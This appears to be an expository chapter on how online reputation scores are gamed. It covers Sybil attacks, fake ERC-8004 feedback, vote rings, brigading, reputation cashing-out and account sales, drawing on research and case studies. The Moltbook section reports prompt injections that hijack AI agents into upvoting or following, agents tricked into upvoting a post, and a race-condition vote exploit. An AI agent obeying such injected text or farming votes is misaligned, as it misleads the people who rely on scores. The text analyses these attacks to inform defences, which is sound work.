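The attacker now owns an account that ties for first place, although no honest account follows it. None of the steps depends on how PageRank works, so the same attack succeeds against any symmetric score.

Copying a network of a million accounts would be a lot of trouble, which might make the theorem seem academic. But Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version, in which no symmetric score is safe even from an attacker who adds only one account. For PageRank the calculation is short. Suppose a newcomer with no followers opens one puppet, and the two follow each other and nobody else. The newcomer's score $x$ must then satisfy

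$$x = 1 + 0.85\,(1 + 0.85x)$$

so $x$ is about 6.7. One puppet has put the newcomer above A, who has six genuine followers. Three puppets would give about 12.8 and put the newcomer above B.

The theorem rules out detecting Sybils from the ratings alone if every account starts with the same standing. It leaves open other means of detection, such as checking when the accounts were opened or who paid for them.

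### Starting from an account the reader trusts

One defence against false accounts is to calculate scores from a particular starting point, usually the reader's own account. The max-flow method treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and an account's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the reader.

Suppose the reader trusts P and Q at 5 each, P trusts the attacker at 2, and Q trusts the attacker at 1. The attacker scores 3. If the attacker creates 1,000 fake accounts that rate one another at 100, none of them can score more than 3, because trust from the reader can reach them only through P's and Q's ratings of the attacker. If the attacker instead copies the whole network, the copies all score 0, because no chain of trust leads from the reader to them.

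The attacker can still move up the ranking by lowering others' scores. If a rival scores 4 and half of that comes through the attacker's good rating of the rival, withdrawing the rating drops the rival to 2. Loiseau notes that another method, PathRank, prevents this as well. It scores each account by the best path to it from the starting point. An account ahead of the attacker is nearer to the start, so its best path can't run through the attacker.

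The most obvious drawback of getting around the theorem by scoring from a starting point is that the site no longer has a neutral public score. If each reader is the starting point, everyone sees different scores, and a reader who hasn't rated anybody sees none. If the site chooses the starting point, it decides whose friends score well. An honest group that nobody near the starting point knows will score 0, the same as a group of fake accounts.

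Small scores can also add up. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues study networks in which members do jobs for one another and use reputation to decide whom to help. If a score of 3 is enough to get one free job, the 1,000 puppets can collect 1,000 free jobs, although none outscores the attacker. Stannat and colleagues therefore divide the total reputation of all the attacker's accounts by the reputation the attacker earned through real work. Under max-flow, this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds puppets.

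Their own standard requires the ratio to stay finite, so anyone who wants unlimited work from the network must contribute an unlimited amount. They concede that this may look loose, since an attacker could still get back ten times their contribution. But stricter rules must discount strangers' reports more heavily, which gives honest strangers less credit for real work. At the extreme, a rule that gives everyone the same score is completely safe from Sybils but useless.

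### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) opens with cases from online health support groups. One woman pretended to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was banished from that too, and was last heard of in another group, saying she was dying of AIDS. In a forum for parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 deceived members for months. The members then started checking that newcomers really were parents, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

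The article models this as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between random pairs of members. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1.

When names are permanent, a simple rule keeps members honest. They cooperate with newcomers and with anybody who followed the rule in the last round, and they cheat anybody who broke it. A member who cheats gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 in that round, but −1 instead of 1 in the next. Because the later loss is twice the gain, the rule deters cheating as long as members have at least an even chance of staying for another round.

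The rule fails when people can change names for free, because a cheat can avoid the penalty by taking a new name and everyone will cooperate with the apparent newcomer. The community can make the rule work again by treating all newcomers as it would treat a known cheat, for at least their first round. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. Nobody then gains by switching names, since a new name brings the same treatment as a bad one.

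Dues are wasteful, because each time a veteran cheats a newcomer the pair gets 1 between them instead of 2. If a tenth of the members are new in any round and veterans cheat all of them, about 18 percent of meetings pair a newcomer with a veteran, and the community loses about 9 percent of what full cooperation would produce. Trusting newcomers until they misbehave would be better, but Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where a few members are malicious or occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do substantially better than dues. The one apparent exception is a rule under which everybody stops cooperating for good after a single offence, and it fails as soon as somebody makes a mistake.

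The model assumes that members can see everybody's full history and care only about their payoffs, whereas many real people would stay honest under any name. It best explains why communities that attract cheats are hard on new members.

Scores have the same problem. If new accounts start at 0, anybody below 0 does better by opening a new one, so people won't keep a score lower than a newcomer's. Under the beta estimate, the hidden agent with 2 likes and 6 dislikes can go from 0.30 to 0.50 by registering again. The Wilson bound gives a newcomer 0, so registering again gains nothing, but every honest beginner then starts level with the worst agents. Apache Answer's floor on downvotes leaves an unpopular agent little reason to start again, but also little to lose.

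Friedman and Resnick consider charging newcomers money instead. A fee moves money from one party to another, whereas a long registration form wastes time. But any fee high enough to deter a cheat will also keep out some honest people who would gain little from joining.

Their preferred solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. A certificate provider checks each person's identity and gives them only one pseudonym per community, using encryption so that nobody can link it to them. An exposed impostor couldn't return to the same community, and if several support groups counted as one community, exclusion from one could mean exclusion from all. People with a stigmatised illness would still be anonymous. eBay tried something weaker by letting members change names and keep their feedback, but according to the article, a cheat could always register again with a new email address and no trace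 of the old record.

### ERC-8004, a public register of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. It went live in January 2026 on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. It is meant for agents that hire and pay other agents run by strangers. One part of the register lists agents, another stores feedback about them, and a third is for independent checks of their work.

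The rules for giving feedback in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* became looser over time. In the original draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task gave its client permission to rate it afterwards. A later draft still required signed permission and fixed the scale at 0 to 100. According to that draft, the requirement only partly prevents spam, since an agent can always give permission to accounts it controls. The requirement also let an agent choose who could rate it. The version in use has dropped it, so any account can now post feedback about any agent except one that it owns or operates.

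Each feedback record consists of a number, up to two labels of the rater's choosing, and an optional link to a file with details. The software that holds the register doesn't keep an official score. Anyone who wants a score picks which raters and labels to include and gets a plain average. A rater pays a small transaction fee but doesn't have to show that they dealt with the agent.

Xiong, Li and colleagues examined the register on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 13, 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, first published that June, they concluded that the feedback, as it stands, can't serve as a trust signal.

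One reason is that the numbers don't measure the same thing. Some raters used 0 to 100, others used 0 to 5, and some recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. Even records with the same "review" label mixed two scales, so a 4 could be a very good score or a very bad one. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the register, counts only values from 0 to 100 with labels that look like ratings. This helps with the mixed scales but doesn't filter out fake ratings.

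The average is also easy to move. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to 0, because the software accepts almost any number. Capping ratings at 100 prevents this trick but leaves ordinary inflation. To raise an agent with $n$ ratings and an average of $m$ to a target $\tau$, an attacker needs

$$k = n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau}$$

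perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two of them to reach 90. The typical agent needs only one, and on each blockchain at least 68 percent need no more than five.

### Tracing who paid for the raters

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil accounts by tracing how raters' accounts were first funded. A new blockchain account can't do much until somebody sends it currency for transaction fees, and that first payment stays on the public ledger. The researchers traced each rater back through these first payments. If several raters traced back to the same ordinary account, the researchers flagged them as a group probably acting together. They then deleted all the flagged feedback and recalculated the scores.

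| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Scored feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of one fake record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

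On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged accounts had produced nearly all the feedback about more than 4,000 agents.

Sharing a first funder doesn't prove that one person runs the accounts. Two strangers might have withdrawn currency from the same exchange, or a company might have paid its customers' fees. The researchers left out payments from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary accounts. The method can also miss an attacker who funds every account from a different source. The flagged share could therefore be too high or too low.

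The behaviour of the flagged accounts makes innocent explanations less likely. The largest groups went through long lists of agents, leaving the same few scores and labels each time. Evidence that does not rely on funding supports the same conclusion. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7 and 100 percent of records had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, 93.8 percent of raters had never made the kind of payment agents there use to pay one another.

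Much of this activity doesn't look like agents praising themselves. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. The lower scores could be slander, but it seems more likely that scripts posted the feedback in bulk for some other reason, such as making a project look busy.

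The sums at stake are small so far. According to Xiong and colleagues, a typical agent on Base has received 70 cents in payments, which is 259 times the cost of a fake record. The average is $16.74, excluding payments that the researchers couldn't tie to one agent. Few people would bother to commit fraud by hand for such sums, but a script could do it thousands of times.

OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, looked only at Ethereum, up to June 9, and found that about 95 percent of registered agents had no rater. Agents seldom rated other agents, and most feedback came from ordinary accounts outside the register. A commenter on the post suggested that agents may be dealing with one another elsewhere and leaving few records on the ledger. This is possible, but a buyer who consults the register can't see those dealings.

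### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues want the register to fix a scale for each label and to replace the average with a median, which one extreme rating can't move. But an attacker can control the median by posting slightly more ratings than the honest raters have. Agents on Ethereum have two ratings on average, so three fake ratings would usually be enough.

They also recommend limiting how much each rater can contribute, having found one who rated the same agent 1,181 times. They argue that accounts with the same funder should share one limit, because an attacker can otherwise open a new account whenever the old one reaches its limit. This would stop the crude campaigns in their data, but attackers who know the rule can fund each puppet account separately, which is tedious but inexpensive.

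Their most promising proposal is to tie feedback to a real transaction and to make influence cost more as the stakes rise. Raters might have to put down a deposit, which they lose if somebody successfully disputes the rating, or each rating might count in proportion to the money the rater had paid the agent. Requiring only proof of payment would be easier to cheat, since an agent's owner could pay the agent from a second account and get the money back.

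A middleman's fee would make it cost money to fake business. Nearly all the payment proofs on Base (668 of 669) came from jobs on one platform, which holds the client's money until the work is finished and then keeps part of it. If such a platform kept 5 percent, an owner would have to spend $5 to fake $100 worth of business. The drawback is that wealthy customers would have much more say than real customers who pay little.

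*AgentValve* (2026) proposes protecting buyers by limiting how much money an inflated score can put at risk. Without a limit, an AI agent that decides to pay based on a public score alone can lose any amount, because nothing in the score limits the payment. The proposal seems sensible whatever happens to the register, since a buyer who never risks more than a few cents on a stranger has much less need to know whether the stranger's ratings are real.

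### Accounts in bulk and votes for sale

Moltbook was even easier to join than ERC-8004 because registration was free. In the site's first week, Gal Nagli, a security researcher at Wiz, reported registering about 500,000 accounts with a single AI agent, since the site didn't limit how fast anyone could sign up. Wiz then found that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. The database listed roughly 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per owner.

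Even an account that never posts can add a like or a follow. The open database also contained the agents' access keys, so an outsider could have acted as any of them until Moltbook secured it. No good estimate exists of how many votes on the site came from puppet accounts or stolen ones.

On human networks, people can pay to use someone else's fake accounts instead of running their own. In 2019, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia paid 16 sellers a total of €300 and received 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Each item cost just over half a cent, close to the price of a fake record on BNB Smart Chain. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the purchases were still in place. The researchers reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms, and 95 percent of those were still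 active three weeks later.

In 2018 *The New York Times* investigated Devumi, an American company that had sold about 200 million Twitter followers. Devumi drew them from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, many of which it sold repeatedly. The newspaper paid $225 for 25,000 followers, about a cent each. Some of the accounts used the names and photographs of real people, including teenagers.

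The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Devumi in 2019. In August 2024 it issued a general rule, in force since that October, that bans selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots or hijacked accounts. The ban applies only if the person knew or should have known that the indicators were fake. The indicators must also be capable of misrepresenting somebody's importance for a commercial purpose, so the ban probably doesn't cover a teenager who buys followers to impress classmates.

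The rule lets the commission fine sellers it can reach more than $50,000 for each violation. Most of the sellers in the 2019 purchase were in Russia, where an American fine has little effect. The definition also doesn't fit AI communities well. If likes from bots are fake, then all likes on Moltbook are fake. The useful distinction there is whether an agent voted on its own initiative or because somebody paid its owner.

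### Outvoting honest raters in Cairn

Cairn, the service that lets AI agents rate tools and one another, limits the effect of any one rating by pulling scores with a low confidence value towards 0.5. When a new tool receives a single rating of 0, its beta estimate is 1/3 but the confidence is only 1/4, so the published score is

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12 \approx 0.46$$

The effect is small, as intended. However, ten fake accounts that each give a 0 in quick succession lower the score to 0.18, so a site that hid everything scoring below 0.5 would let one dishonest user hide any newcomer.

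Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in September 2026 with simulated agents that used one another's services and then rated them. Some agents gave dishonest ratings. Slanderers gave everybody a 0, while colluders gave 1 to members of their own group and 0 to everyone else. Others cheated in their work but rated honestly. Camouflaged agents, for example, worked properly until they had a good record and then began giving wrong answers.

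With honest raters, the scores differed from each agent's actual success rate by only 0.017 on average. Dishonest raters did little harm while they were a minority, because honest ratings still outweighed theirs. As slanderers approached half of the population, the system began to rate nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy, and detection of colluding groups collapsed at about the same point. The scores did not worsen gradually over a long stretch, so users had little warning.

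Camouflage was easier to handle. Within the simulated period, Cairn caught 95 percent of the agents that turned bad, and a longer run caught the rest. But a caught agent then received little work, and its bad record faded. Other agents tried it again, and it cheated a few more of them before its score fell again.

Avoiding low scorers entirely made detection much worse. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 when a system flags all the liars and nobody else. The score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with high scores. When they refused to deal with anyone who scored below 0.5 or was too little known, it fell to 0.07, because nobody used the liars' services and so nobody rated them.

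These results come from a simple model in which raters always know whether an answer was right. Real raters make mistakes, which would probably bring the breaking point below one half. More importantly, the model fixed the number of accounts. An attacker who can open accounts freely can outnumber the community instead of persuading half of it.

When a system discounts old ratings quickly, an attacker needs fewer false ratings to outweigh honest ones. With Cairn's half-life of three days, ten perfect ratings from nine days ago together count as much as 1.25 new ones, so two new ratings of 0 are enough to take the score below 0.5. The attacker has to outnumber only the honest raters of the past few days, and a rarely used tool may have none. The attacker's ratings fade just as fast, though, so the attack must continue for as long as the damage is to last. Cairn requires an access key before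 an agent can submit ratings, but Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

### Charging for entry

If an attacker can win by having more accounts than the honest members, then getting an account or casting a vote has to take some effort or expense. Traupman describes schemes that require a new user's computer to do a heavy calculation, or the user to solve a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for programs. Neither suits a community of AI agents. Anybody with a few machines can easily do the calculation, and a puzzle that did stop programs would keep out the members the site is for.

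Cairn could ask for proof of payment wherever agents pay for the tools they rate, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for ERC-8004. The cost would fall mainly on people who rate tools they haven't used. But many of the tools and data sources in Cairn are free, and a payment rule would leave them without ratings. The rule wouldn't work for votes on ordinary forum posts either, since nobody pays to read the posts.

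Proof of personhood would suit those cases better. It is a newer name for Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, and its best-known provider, World, issues one credential to each person after scanning their irises. Because the credential belongs to the person, a site could let somebody run 88 AI agents and count all their votes as one, which on Moltbook would have reduced 1.5 million possible voters to about 17,000. Whitewashing would also be harder, since a new agent would inherit its owner's record.

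Somebody still has to check that each person gets only one credential, and everyone else has to trust that party with their iris scans or identity papers. People who can't or won't provide them would lose their vote. The credential also can't show who is using it. Somebody with no interest in the community could lend theirs to a vote seller for a few dollars. That is far more than half a cent per like, but an attacker who needs only a few dozen votes could still afford it.

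## Gaming a score with genuine votes

Even if every account on a site belongs to a different person, the site's scores can mislead, because members can vote for reasons unrelated to the quality of a post. They can also earn genuine ratings for a dishonest purpose.

### Karma farming

Karma farming means posting whatever draws votes. On Stack Overflow, a member earns 2 points for each accepted edit to somebody else's post. In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021) studied what members had written about cheating on the site. One complaint was that many people made small, meaningless edits just for the points.

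This is a case of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more generally in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If edits earned nothing, people would make them mostly to fix something, and a member's edit count would be a fair guide to how much they had improved the site. Once edits earn points, some people make them for the points, so the count becomes a worse guide.

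The best-known case among AI agents is a Moltbook post from early 2026 by an account called SelfOrigin. Its title predicted that the post would get a lot of upvotes and take first place in the site's general forum, and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. In *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, Spinner and Illingworth recorded 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments. They report that the post reached the top of the leaderboard, and think it worked because agents respond readily to confident, direct claims.

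Other data cast doubt on both the ranking and the votes. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the ten most upvoted posts published before February 1. All had more than 53,000 upvotes, and SelfOrigin's post was not among them, though it may have led a trending list for a time. By the end of January, only 12,684 agents had created a post or a forum, less than half the number of upvotes on SelfOrigin's post. Others may have voted without posting, but Moltbook doesn't publish who cast each vote, so outsiders can't check.

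One agent may also have voted many times. According to The AI Times' *Security Researcher Exposes Critical Moltbook Vulnerabilities* (2026), SelfOrigin demonstrated a race condition in the voting system. A server with this flaw checks whether an agent has already voted, then records the vote. If an agent sends hundreds of votes at the same moment, they can all pass the check before the server records any of them. In the later data of *Form Without Function*, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook had probably deleted the inflated posts or corrected their totals by then. If it left the karma in place, that could also explain the account with 235,000 karma and only four posts.

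Evidence is mixed on whether agents do what a post tells them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections (text written to hijack an agent that reads it) in the site's first 72 hours, including examples that could make an agent upvote a post or follow an account. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a message that asked agents to post in one particular forum and to copy the invitation into all their future posts. A few agents complied, but seven bots produced most of the traffic, and activity died down when those bots stopped. Liking a post is a much smaller request, so agents may comply with it more often.

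Repetition seems to draw attention more reliably. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that 413 of 20,040 Moltbook posts had the title "Help my dream come true - uwu queen", and all of them were tied to a persona called MizukiAI. When they ranked about 14,000 agents by PageRank, treating each comment as a link to the post's author, MizukiAI came third. Some of the commenters may have belonged to the same campaign.

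In a LessWrong note, maddi compares Moltbook to a "reward-hacking pinball machine", with upvotes and replies as the reward. The comparison is a little loose, because votes on Moltbook don't retrain the models. As maddi notes, agents learned from the human internet what tends to get attention. Owners who want karma can also change their agents' instructions.

The usual defense is to cap the points a member can gain from votes. Stack Overflow's limit is 200 points a day, or 20 upvotes at 10 points each. This removes most of the points a single viral post would earn, but an honest member whose excellent answer gets 60 upvotes in a day also receives 200 points instead of 600. A member who farms votes slowly loses nothing, since 20 upvotes a day still bring 73,000 points a year.

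### Vote rings

In a vote ring, members agree to upvote one another. On the forum from the database example, a like is worth 10 points, so six friends who each post once a day and like all of one another's posts would each gain 50 points a day. An identity check would not expose the ring, because all six are real people.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found vote rings more often than any other scheme in Stack Overflow members' reports. Typically one friend asks a question, another answers it within minutes, the first accepts the answer, and the whole group votes. In a 2016 case, a ring had been upvoting poor or incorrect answers. A moderator deleted the account of a member who had contributed little else and sternly warned friends with more substantial records, and staff cancelled their votes.

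Some rings also exploit bounties, the points a member can offer from their own total for a good answer. The asker can award the bounty to a friend, who may have just reworded a stranger's answer. A bounty also draws attention to the question, so a member can spend 50 points on one and earn back more than that in upvotes from friends.

Stack Overflow doesn't reveal who voted for whom, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for voting rings in the questions and answers. They started with about 21,000 members who had answered at least one of each other's questions and searched for clusters whose members dealt only with one another. One version of the method flagged clusters with at least eight answers among their members, all given within 24 hours. It found 37 clusters with 111 members in total, and Stack Overflow had cancelled points for 73 percent of those members. Among members whose scores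 had risen faster than average, the figure was 7 percent, although the researchers checked only three months of that group's history.

Cancelled points are also weak evidence of cheating. Stack Overflow removes points when a voter's account is deleted, even at the voter's own request. It also reverses votes when one member votes on many of another's posts in a short time. Its help page gives an innocent example, in which someone reads a great answer and then upvotes everything else by that author. One member lost 1,820 points to such a reversal on one day in September 2018, which represents at least 182 upvotes at a maximum of 10 points each.

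Reversal therefore takes some real admirers' votes away from honest authors. It probably hurts small specialist groups most. If only five people on a site understand an obscure program, they will answer one another's questions quickly and vote for the answers, much as a voting ring would. A careful ring, on the other hand, can spread its votes over weeks and like some strangers' posts too.

Many people who organise votes don't think of it as cheating. A reader of *Please don't vote brigade*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes well-meaning people asking for upvotes in work chat channels. Poynter (2014) reported that Reddit had told news organisations that year not to pass their submissions around to co-workers for upvotes, because it counts that as vote cheating. The co-workers may sincerely like the article, but they vote because somebody asked them to, while most readers who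 like a post never vote.

Goodhart's law fits vote rings less neatly than it fits pointless edits. Members of a ring are still after points, but they don't need to change what they write. The ring changes who votes and why, so the score becomes misleading even if the posts stay the same.

### Coordinated downvoting

A group can also vote together against someone else, which Reddit users call brigading. Reddit's *Disrupting Communities* forbids organised groups of people or bots from voting together to target a particular post or a user's posts.

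A small group can change a post's score substantially because so few people vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only about 0.25 percent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. At that rate, a post seen by 4,000 visitors gets about ten votes. Even if all of those are upvotes, ten people who agree to downvote the post can cancel them.

Ten opponents downvoting a post will do more damage if they vote early. Suppose a forum hides posts that reach −4, and a post has 3 likes when the ten downvote it. The score falls to −7 and the post disappears, so several hundred members who might have liked it never see it. *DimensionRank* (2020) points out that Reddit's ranking can't prevent this because it cannot distinguish the attackers from the community they are attacking.

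Few cases have been measured, partly because Reddit slightly randomises the scores it displays to make cheating harder. Bitcoin Magazine describes how a user called BashCo logged the first vote on each new comment, which seemed to escape the randomising. A fast first downvote may be a sign of an organised group, but it could also come from one quick reader who disagrees.

Researchers funded by Radio Free Asia measured the effect by voting on Reddit themselves. They pushed one post on r/worldnews, a large news forum, down from 70 points to 30, according to Vice's *Researchers Apologize for Gaming Reddit with Fake Accounts*. They used fake accounts, which made this a Sybil attack, but downvotes from the same number of real opponents would lower the score just as much.

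Members may also stop posting, and reversing the votes does not recover the comments they never wrote. In interviews for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of Reddit's gun forums, members feared mass downvoting when they posted among opponents, and sometimes in forums that shared their own views, where they suspected outsiders of voting. Karma lost in one forum lowers a member's total for the whole site.

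The same countermeasures apply, but with different drawbacks. Reversing linked votes works against a large, fast attack but may miss a small one. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a member whose attacker twice chose only three or four of the member's top-rated questions. Reddit limits how far downvotes can lower a post, which protects victims but also posts that deserve the downvotes. A forum could let only approved members vote, but then newcomers could no longer join and take part without knowing anyone. The gun-forum study suggests showing moderators where votes come from, which would keep the forum open but give voters less privacy.

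Brigading only partly fits Goodhart's law. The attackers don't want a high score for themselves, and most wouldn't care about the victim's score if it didn't affect who saw the post. They use the score to harm the victim, so a site could limit the harm by making less depend on it.

### Spending a reputation

An agent can also build a good reputation by dealing honestly in small matters and then use it to cheat in a large one. Suppose it gains 1 from each honest deal, one deal per round, and that each round its good name keeps 95 percent of its value to the agent. The missing 5 percent might be the chance that the site closes or the owner loses interest. The value of staying honest forever is

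$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20$$

If cheating brings a one-time gain of $G$ and nobody deals with the agent afterwards, a self-interested agent should cheat when $G$ exceeds 20. The threshold is 100 at 99 percent and 10 at 90 percent.

A good record doesn't make an agent safe for deals of every size. It can even make cheating more likely, because people offer bigger deals to an agent they trust. An agent that makes ten honest deals and then steals 50 in the eleventh round gets a total value of about 38, compared with 20 if it stays honest.

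The threshold falls if the cheat can return under a new name. If newcomers earn nothing for five rounds and then do as well as before, the cheat loses only the gains from the current round and those five, together worth about 5.3, so a theft of 6 is worthwhile.

In April 2012, a highly rated seller called Tony76 on Silk Road, an illegal drug market on the dark web, announced a sale, asked buyers to release their payments before delivery, and disappeared with the money. Complaints could lower the seller's rating only after buyers had waited for parcels that never came, which was too late to protect them.

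This case is the hardest to fit to Goodhart's law. The score is accurate until the theft, since every deal was honest and every buyer was right to be satisfied. The agent may even have behaved well because of the score, as the site intended. But Goodhart's original version still applies, because the link between past and future honesty breaks down. When agents can profit from a good record, some build one in order to cheat, so a good record becomes a weaker sign of future honesty.

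Scores weighted by the size of the deal help, provided the site weights them properly. Suppose a seller has completed 50 honest sales at $2 each and now offers a $500 laptop. Counting each sale as one like gives a beta estimate of 51/52, or 0.98. Counting each dollar as a like gives 101/102, which is no warning at all. The site should instead measure the record against the deal on offer. The seller's $100 of past trade is a fifth of $500, so it counts as 0.2 likes:

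$$\frac{0.2+1}{0.2+2} \approx 0.55$$

That is barely above a newcomer's 0.5. A bookseller with 2,000 sales at $5 would get 0.95 for the same laptop.

The method puts honest people who have traded only in small things at a disadvantage. A student who has sold 50 paperbacks and now wants to sell a real laptop looks almost like a stranger, and may have to accept a lower price or pay a middleman to hold the money. The method also needs a price for each deal, which forum posts don't have. If somebody gives sound database advice for a year and then recommends a malicious program, the site has no prices to compare.

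### Sold accounts

An owner who doesn't want to cheat anybody directly can sell the account instead. In the example, the account is worth 20 to an honest buyer. A cheat who expects to steal 50 with it can pay up to 50, so cheats will tend to outbid honest buyers. Selling also suits an owner who is about to leave the site, because the account's reputation would otherwise be worth nothing to them.

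Some Reddit communities try to keep out bad accounts by removing posts from new or low-karma ones. This creates some of the demand for older accounts with some karma, especially among spammers. Reddit plans to rely less on account age and karma, which may lower the price of these accounts as well as help newcomers.

The buyer of an account needs only its password or access key, and the score stays the same after the sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that the keys exposed in Moltbook's open database included those of high-karma agents. Readers would have seen the same name and karma whether the owner, a thief or a buyer controlled the account.

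Sites can look for signs that an account has been sold, such as a sudden change of device, country or writing style, and freeze the account or reset its score. An honest member who moves abroad and buys a new laptop may trigger the same alarm. A change of style is even weaker evidence of a sale for AI agents, because switching to a better language model also changes the style. Resetting the score would then penalize the owner for upgrading, but keeping it would give the new model a record it didn't earn.
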